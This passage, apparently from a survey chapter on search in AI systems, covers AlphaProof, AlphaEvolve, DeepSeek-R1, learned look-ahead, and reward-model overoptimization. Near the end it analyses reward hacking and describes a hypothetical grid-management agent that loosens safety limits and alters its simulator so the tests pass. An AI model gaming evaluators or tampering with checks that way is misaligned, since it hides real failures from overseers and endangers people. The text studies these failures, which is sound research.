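The search is a form of MCTS. Starting from the statement to prove, the program repeatedly follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of (slightly simplified)

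γᵀ⁻¹ + *c* × π(*a* | *s*) × √*N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

Here *T* is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish, counting *a*, and γ is a discount factor, so short proofs score higher. π is the probability the network gives the tactic, *c* sets the weight of exploration, and *N* counts visits, as in RAP. Unlike RAP's exploration bonus, which does not depend on the model's probability for an action, this one is proportional to π, so the program spends little time on tactics with low probability.

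When the program reaches a new state, it samples several tactics, tries them in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then passes the network's estimate back up the path. When the proof splits into parts, the program favors the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any part does.

AlphaProof's training began with next-token prediction on code and mathematical text, then used about 300,000 steps from human proofs. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong but still useful, because AlphaProof could search for a proof or disproof of any statement. The network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

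This training moved part of the search into the network. The finished network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, it continued training at the time of use. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network trained on them. The table gives the share of problems solved, with computation measured on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

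| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam (undergraduate) problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Making the search 360 times longer added 10 to 12 percentage points. At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest in the competition, after two to three days of extra training on each. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

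The network's estimates guide the search, but Lean checks the proofs, so a bad estimate wastes computation without letting a false proof through. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If the problem was mistranslated into Lean, a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, apply explicit search to programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The loop is short:

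```
database = the starting program and its scores
repeat:
    pick a parent program and some other earlier programs from the database
    show them to a language model and ask for a change to the parent
    apply the change and run the evaluation function
    add the new program and its scores to the database
```

Two Gemini models write the changes, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The database favors high-scoring programs but also preserves variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. The user can also order the tests by difficulty, which saves compute because programs that fail the easy tests are dropped before the harder ones are run.

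AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49, and the new method was the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. The evaluation function measured the lowest number of multiplications a program achieved and how often it reached that number from random starts. It rounded each solution to whole or half numbers so that a program could not score well through a numerical error. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successful mutations to reach one of the evolved programs. Each mutation starts from a selected program, so the effects of selection compound, as they do in stepwise search.

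Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems that ask for a mathematical object with some best possible property, such as the densest packing of shapes. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve searched for the object indirectly, by having the language model write search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this "search mode" and explains that the model, which takes a lot of compute to run, designs a search strategy that can then run many times with little compute and without the model.

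AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, so it can't handle tasks that require experiments by hand. Researchers continue to build on it. In May 2026, *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* used an open-source version to look for large grids of zeros and ones that don't contain a forbidden pattern.

### Handing the loop to an agent

In AlphaEvolve, people designed the loop, and the language model only fills in one step. Newer systems give coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, more of the loop to control. *AgentDiscover* (2026), from October, describes several degrees of this. In a system called Vesper, the agent can consult the database of earlier attempts, but a fixed rule chooses the parent program before the agent starts. Meta-Harness has no such rule. Its agent reads every earlier attempt, with scores and records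 of what happened, and decides what to change next. (Meta-Harness improves the software around a model instead of solving a discovery task.)

AgentDiscover leaves the whole search to the agent and keeps only the verifier outside. It also periodically clears the agent's context, so the agent doesn't have to reread an ever longer history and can more easily find new ideas. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* gave agents a role in tree search for formal verification, which means proving that software meets its specification. The usual method in Lean pairs a tactic model trained by reinforcement learning with a program that expands candidate steps and backtracks when they fail.

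When an agent runs the search, the score is still external and anyone can read it. But the reasons for trying one program and neglecting another are now inside the model, or at best in any notes it writes.

### Reasoning that backtracks in text

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that does without the search program altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model. For each question, the program sampled 16 answers and gave a reward for a correct final result and another for following a simple format. It then compared each answer's reward *r* with those of its group:

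advantage = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose all answers follow the format and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct answers' text and lowers that of the wrong ones. No part of the reward is for taking steps, checking or searching.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives. In one example, an intermediate version starts squaring both sides of an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", then returns to the original equation and starts again. Selection outside the model still helped, as a majority vote over 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

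The effect is probably not due to the base model having learned this style from the published outputs of earlier reasoning models. DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before the first such model, OpenAI's o1. In this experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search

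DeepSeek had also tried to train its model the way AlphaZero learned to play games. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and MCTS searched over those steps, guided by a value model. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and planned to repeat the cycle.

DeepSeek's paper reports two obstacles. First, the number of possible continuations of a text grows far faster than the number of moves in chess. DeepSeek therefore capped how many continuations each node could have, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model, which guides every step of the search, was hard to train because it had to judge unfinished reasoning. Without a value model that kept improving, repeated rounds of search and training did not improve the main model.

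DeepSeek also gave up on step-level reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, for three reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the reward model has to be retrained, which takes more resources.

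DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove these methods can't work. It accepts that step-level reward models are good at reranking answers and guiding a search, and that MCTS with an existing value model can improve answers at inference.

AlphaProof succeeded with much the same method, and Lean accounts for much of the difference. Lean's tactics provide ready-made steps, and Lean rejects invalid ones at once. Every accepted proof also shows exactly how many tactics remained at each point, which gives the value network reliable numbers to learn from. Ordinary reasoning has none of these advantages, but tree search has since returned to the training of reasoning models. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a tree of steps for each problem and chooses the next node to expand from all the open ends of the tree instead of descending from the root. It then extracts correct, incorrect and incomplete paths,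 with a value for every step.

### Learning from written-out searches

R1-Zero learned to backtrack without being shown examples. A more direct way to teach a model to search is to run a search program, record every step as text, and train the model on that record.

Gandhi and colleagues did this in *Stream of Search* (2024) with Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They trained a small model from scratch on records of simple search programs, including the dead ends. Its success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on ideal solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

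Searchformer, which Lehnert and colleagues introduced the same year, learned from records of A\*, a classic algorithm for finding shortest paths. On Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, it found an optimal solution to 93.7% of new puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had learned from. By then it was no longer carrying out A\*, so the code of A\* did not fully describe what it did.

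Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, compared the two ways of searching in chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. They first trained language models to keep track of the board and judge positions. In the external version, MCTS called the model to propose and evaluate moves, without a game engine. In the internal version, the model learned to write out a search tree as text and then name its move. Both versions were substantially stronger than the model without search. The work reached grandmaster level in chess while considering a number of positions closer to a human player's.

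Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, explain why such records might be necessary. Textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts that led to them. Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

*q* → *z*₁ → … → *z*ₖ → (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *a*)

where *q* is the question, the *z* are unpublished thoughts, the *s* are the printed steps and *a* is the answer. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 IMO, which asks about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it meets another. The solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. The first sentence chooses a line with about half the points on each side, which makes sense only to someone who already knows how the proof ends. A model that has seen only finished proofs must therefore write that first sentence without having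 done the exploring. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part the "meta chain-of-thought" and propose training models on written-out searches, followed by reinforcement learning.

They cite tests on competition mathematics as evidence that existing models already search in this way. Most models except OpenAI's o1 series wrote solutions about as long as human ones, and o1's lead generally grew with difficulty. This fits the theory, but a longer text gives a model more computation whether or not it is searching, so length alone can't show that the extra text is a search. R1-Zero complicates the practical proposal because it learned to backtrack by being rewarded for correct answers. Written-out searches may therefore speed up the learning without being essential to it.

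### Look-ahead in a single pass

Besides searching in text, a model might search within a single pass through its layers, considering future moves as it turns an input into an output.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a network with MCTS, but they studied the network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

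For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the strong network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran the strong network on the original board, but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the altered board. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, the original values for that square had held information it used to find the move.

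The square where the third move (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) would land mattered a great deal. Replacing that square's values in one middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the values of the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

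Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from that later square back to the first move's square. The connection is a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe, a small model trained to read the network's internal values, identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

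The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how the network plays ordinary positions. The results also concern only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) later found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, apparently close to the limit, and some evidence that the network considers more than one branch. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move.

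Leela's network learned to imitate the results of MCTS run by an earlier version of the network, so its training rewarded it for reaching the conclusions of a long search in a single forward pass.

The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had no such teacher. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game responds to its actions. The researchers looked inside it for concepts that a planner would need and found that it forms plans before acting. When they changed these plans, the agent's behavior changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than finding that the plans can be read, because a network can contain information it never uses.

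### Does training favor inner search?

Hubinger and others argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training might well produce networks that search. Doing a complex task by following rules takes many rules. A search procedure with a simple goal can work out the right action as needed and takes less space to describe, so training should favor search if it favors simple solutions.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), an online essay, objects that this argument measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores how long the program takes to run. Human programmers care about length because their own time is limited, but a network in training has a fixed amount of computation per pass, which the essay illustrates with a limit of 50 sequential steps. Evaluating many candidates takes computation that the network could have used for a better direct rule,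 so training should usually produce a large collection of rules of thumb.

The essay makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes, and Sokoban would fall under that exception. The essay is less certain about the AlphaZero network, which learns to imitate a search, but expects that the network does not do any searching of its own. The results on Leela, a network of the same family, are partial evidence against this, though looking ahead along one line of moves is less than comparing many.

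Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. The essay defines it as a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that search means any general method that accepts a wide range of goals and finds plans for them. People solving hard problems evaluate few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. This is search under Wentworth's definition but not under the essay's.

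The argument from fixed computation is also weaker for models that reason in text. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a model like R1-Zero can do more computation by writing more. Training that rewards only correct answers can favor a longer search over a better rule of thumb.

### What an observer can still see

In an external search, the evaluator is a separate part of the program, so an engineer can read it, test it on bad candidates or replace it. The engineer can also reduce the number of samples, and can log the rejected candidates to see what the system considered before it acted. As the search moves into the model, engineers can do less of this.

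| System | Objective of the search | Rejected candidates | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | a complete proof in Lean, as short as possible | states in the tree, with visit counts | number of simulations |
| AlphaEvolve | the user's evaluation function | programs in the database, with scores | number of programs tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | known for training, but not for the reasoning itself | only those that appear in the text | roughly, the length of the text |
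| Leela's network alone | nowhere written down | not identified | at most what 15 layers can compute |

DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero is public and simple, but it was used only during training. When the finished model drops one approach and tries another, it relies on whatever standard it learned in training. That standard may be a good estimate of correctness, or it may track something that merely correlated with correctness on the training problems. An engineer can't tell which by reading the code, because the standard is stored in the model's parameters.

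The text gives only a partial view of the rejected candidates. R1-Zero's reward depended on the final answer and the format, so training didn't require the reasoning to be complete or even readable. Its reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

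Search within a single pass doesn't even produce a text to read. Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of selected puzzles and many interventions to identify one future move in a game with exact rules, and they still could not give the algorithm. The Sokoban researchers went further and could change a plan as well as read it, but they knew in advance which concepts a Sokoban plan would need. A general-purpose model may be planning almost anything, so researchers may not know which concepts to look for.

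## What happens when the search is stronger than its evaluator?

Engineers can choose how much to search when the search is external to the model, but more search does not always give better answers. Machine translation provided an early example. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation, and researchers usually looked for a probable one with beam search, which often misses the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds it.

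The program starts with beam search's translation as the best so far, then explores every other way to begin the sentence. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so the program drops a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one found. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences and scored the German output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

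| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one word at a time) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger, highly tuned model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows that quality peaked at a beam width of 10 and that wider beams made the translations too short.

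If a good translation has 20 words, each with probability 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation with probability 0.001 is more probable, although the model would produce it only once in a thousand samples. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. Label smoothing mainly makes translations of normal length less probable, and a related effect on the end-of-sentence token makes the empty one more probable.

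Simple patches did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the source, exact search often returned ones 0.3 to 0.5 times as long. Dividing each score by the translation's length corrected the length, but on about half of the test set exact search still scored 36.4, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of 10. Exact search beat the beam, scoring 37.9, only when it was given the length of the human translation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these models need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

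### The rise and fall of the true score

In translation, the evaluator was the model's own probability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect for reward models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

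As *n* grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-*n* depends only on *n*, the gain in gold score closely follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The following table shows what this means for *n*, using the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

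| Samples *n* | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so under this formula best-of-*n* overoptimizes slowly. Going from 150 samples to 1,000 reduces the gain by a twentieth. Gao and colleagues did not test stepwise search, but it can move much further from the base model for the same number of generated steps, so it could pass the peak sooner.

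The formula for reinforcement learning was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), with different coefficients. This curve is flatter around its peak, and the gain returns to zero only at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some large changes don't affect the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

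Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Two mechanisms shape the curve, and the first is ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score. But well-behaved noise alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second mechanism, in which the search reaches answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

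The experiment can't test what happens when human judgment is wrong, because the gold model was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the trends may not hold once models can.

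### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The best of *n* independent draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log *n*), where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the true qualities of answers are such draws. The KL divergence *K* of best-of-*n* is close to log *n* when *n* is large, so even with a perfect evaluator it gains about σ√(2*K*). Aouad and colleagues prove that no other method with the same KL budget can gain more than σ√(2*K*). This explains the first part of Gao's curve, where the gain is proportional to *d*.

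The data impose a second limit on the gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2*M* answers, or the best of the fraction *p* of them that suit the prompt, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

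Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root fit clearly better than log *M* only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The data show convincingly that gains grow very slowly with more comparisons, but the case for the square root rests more on the theory.

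The rule also suggests that the KL budget should grow like log *M*. Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of about log *n* − 1, so the number of samples *n* should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons *M*. Searching less than this leaves some of the information in the data unused.

The theory alone does not explain why the true score falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. This proxy gives an unfamiliar answer an average score, so extra search stops helping but does no harm. A trained reward model may instead give an unfamiliar answer the highest score.

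### A flaw in the top five percent

An evaluator can rank nearly all answers correctly and still fail under a moderate search. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile in the evaluator's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. The highest-ranked of *n* samples then has an average true value of *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| Samples *n* | Average percentile in the evaluator's ranking | Average true value |
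|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the amount of search beyond which the true reward falls while the evaluator's score still rises. In the table, the threshold is four samples.

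They also state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This would make the best *n* easy to find, but the theorem is too strong as stated because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers up to the 90th percentile of the evaluator's ranking and for those between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.90 for one sample, 0.05 for 50, 0.94 for 5,000 and almost zero for a million, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-*n*, a single peak is guaranteed if the true reward itself rises and then falls only once along the evaluator's ranking, as it does in the table.

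Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which scores a batch of answers with both the evaluator and a more trusted judge, such as a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. It then calculates the setting at which the true reward stops rising. This setting is the number of samples in best-of-*n* and how strongly to favor high scores in soft best-of-*n*. They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and, for evenly spread scores, comes within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting.

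In one test, the evaluator was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, a tuned soft best-of-*n* earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. Another test used small reward models trained on partly mislabeled comparisons. Tuning again avoided the decline, and where the evaluator disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to search. But the method depends on the trusted judge, so it can't correct mistakes the judge shares with the evaluator.

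Another remedy is to keep searching but lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls this "caution" and adapts it from the principle of pessimism in reinforcement learning, which judges an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value instead of an average one. The paper reports that caution counters the decline while preserving the benefits of more samples. The planner from October 2026 did the opposite when it scored each plan by the model most favorable to it, but it could correct its errors by trying a plan and learning from the result, which best-of-*n* with a fixed reward model cannot do.

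### Throwing away the right answer

A stepwise search can also fail by discarding good partial solutions before they are finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search over reasoning steps with repeated sampling on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The beam search used a verifier as its evaluator. One kind of verifier estimated the probability of reaching a correct final answer, and another judged whether each step was correct.

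Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Guided search did better with one finished solution. On MATH, with a verifier that estimated the chance of a correct final answer, repeated sampling caught up at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. The next table shows guided search's lead for one of the two models, DeepSeekMath 7B, with the same kind of verifier.

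| MATH problems | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, with no such problems in training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

The comparison even gave an advantage to guided search, which generated about eight continuations for each one it kept, while repeated sampling generated only the solutions that were counted.

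To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the program discarded all its valid partial solutions at some step. Once that happens, further steps cannot recover the answer. Generating more candidates didn't help, because the same verifier still had to pick out the valid ones.

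Sampling catches up because each extra attempt raises its chance of success, while a guided search is limited by the chance that it discards every valid path. If each independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 97% of the time. A guided search with a 30% chance of discarding every valid path can succeed at most 70% of the time, which repeated sampling passes with 12 attempts. Wider beams reduce the chance of discarding everything, but in these experiments not by enough to stop sampling from catching up.

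Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. In the first, the program chose partial solutions at random, favoring those with high scores, and kept a valid one 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often, depending on the problems and setting. In the second, it completed each partial solution once and scored the finished version, which helped most when it ignored the verifier's score for the unfinished one. They tested single selection steps rather than whole searches, so it's unclear how many more problems these changes would solve.

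Coverage also overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because a user who needs one answer still has to find the correct one among the 32. That selection brings back the problem of overoptimization unless the final check is reliable.

### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

In all these experiments, people chose how strongly the search optimized. Alex Turner's 2022 essay considers an agent that optimizes as strongly as it can. Like the child with the scribble, the agent aims only for a high rating from its evaluator.

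The argument begins with the optimizer's curse. Every evaluation contains some error, so the option that scores highest among many is likely to be overestimated. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the harm is limited. An agent that considers every possible sequence of actions will find the plans that its evaluation overestimates most. Turner thinks this holds even for simple goals, such as making diamonds, because whatever procedure counts the diamonds, some plan will raise the count without making many.

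Turner considers adding an alarm that rejects suspicious plans, but the alarm would have to work on every possible plan, so it is as hard to build as a perfect evaluator. Turner also considers making the evaluator smarter along with the planner, which doesn't obviously help. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but it may not be when the planner can use details of how the evaluator works to design plans that mislead it.

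Turner's alternative is to build an agent that values diamonds themselves. Such an agent may still evaluate its plans, but a high rating is not its goal, so it has no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgment. Turner contrasts a child who wants his mother's approval with one who wants to behave well. The two act alike when young but behave differently as they grow cleverer.

Critics replied that considering only a few plans is not safe in itself. A capable agent's two or three plans have already been selected through some process, and if that process favors the wrong things, the danger remains. Critics also argued that the alternative has a similar problem. Turner asks how anyone could specify a perfect evaluator, but training an agent to value diamonds also requires specifying diamonds somehow. Errors there would matter too, so a fair comparison has to examine both specifications.

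The third reply is that an agent judges which plans are misleading by its own standards, so what its designers would call an exploit might look to the agent like a clever idea. Someone also worried that agents that search less would lose to competitors that search as hard as they can. Turner replied that exhaustive search is wasteful because the agent has to use effort to defend its evaluator against its own search.

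The translation and reward-model experiments support the first half of Turner's argument, since stronger searches found and exploited errors. They also show that the damage can be gradual, but they don't test whether training can produce the kind of agent Turner prefers.

### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes a similar worry as a theorem. In its model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes but gives the agent only an approximate objective. This objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected score.

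Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second result is far worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Random behavior is therefore safe in their model, and only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe.

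The theorem gives the least information about the true preferences that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. In slightly simplified notation,

information ≥ (1/*p*) × [ *v* log(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*)) ]

Here *v* is the value at the safety threshold, and *e* is the value from maximizing a random objective, plus an allowance for its variation. For each outcome, a capable agent that tries to produce it has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. *p* is the highest of these probabilities.

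The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer fixes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. In the simplest case, outcomes fall at random into 1/*p* groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that scores highest under the objective. The highest-scoring outcome therefore has to be safe in most of the groups, and specifying each of these outcomes takes information.

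If *v* = 0.5, *e* = 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, the bracket comes to about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and a collection of texts about what people want could easily be larger. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for a coding agent in a business, which might need perhaps terabytes to specify one safe outcome and have millions or billions of outcomes to cover. The theorem's practical importance thus depends on *p* and *e*, which they estimate roughly but do not measure.

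The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. This is false of human preferences, and reward models are meant to generalize from examples. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that *p* may stay just as small, since similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad groups. In almost any environment, an agent might be able to bring about some future in which the lights stay on, even though each detailed version of that future is very hard to achieve.

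Both versions assume that what people value is independent of what the environment makes possible, but people formed their preferences in the world they live in. Both versions also assume a fixed objective, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting it. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying such ongoing correction.

In their example of a catastrophe, an agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its objective is based on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it, but the theorem concerns how many other tricks there are.

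A third result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that less capability can be better. Some combination of an objective and a limited amount of optimization does better than the untrained policy, however little information the designer can provide, as long as the equally good untrained policies sometimes differ in their results. The theorem doesn't give a way to recognize that combination.

Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to this one, but in theirs too much search with an ideal proxy stops helping without doing harm. They assume that an unevaluated answer is on average as good as the base model's usual answer, while Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome picked by a random objective is far worse than the status quo. The first assumption is reasonable for samples from a language model answering a question, and the second fits an agent that can reach outcomes no ordinary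 behavior would produce.

### Exact checkers

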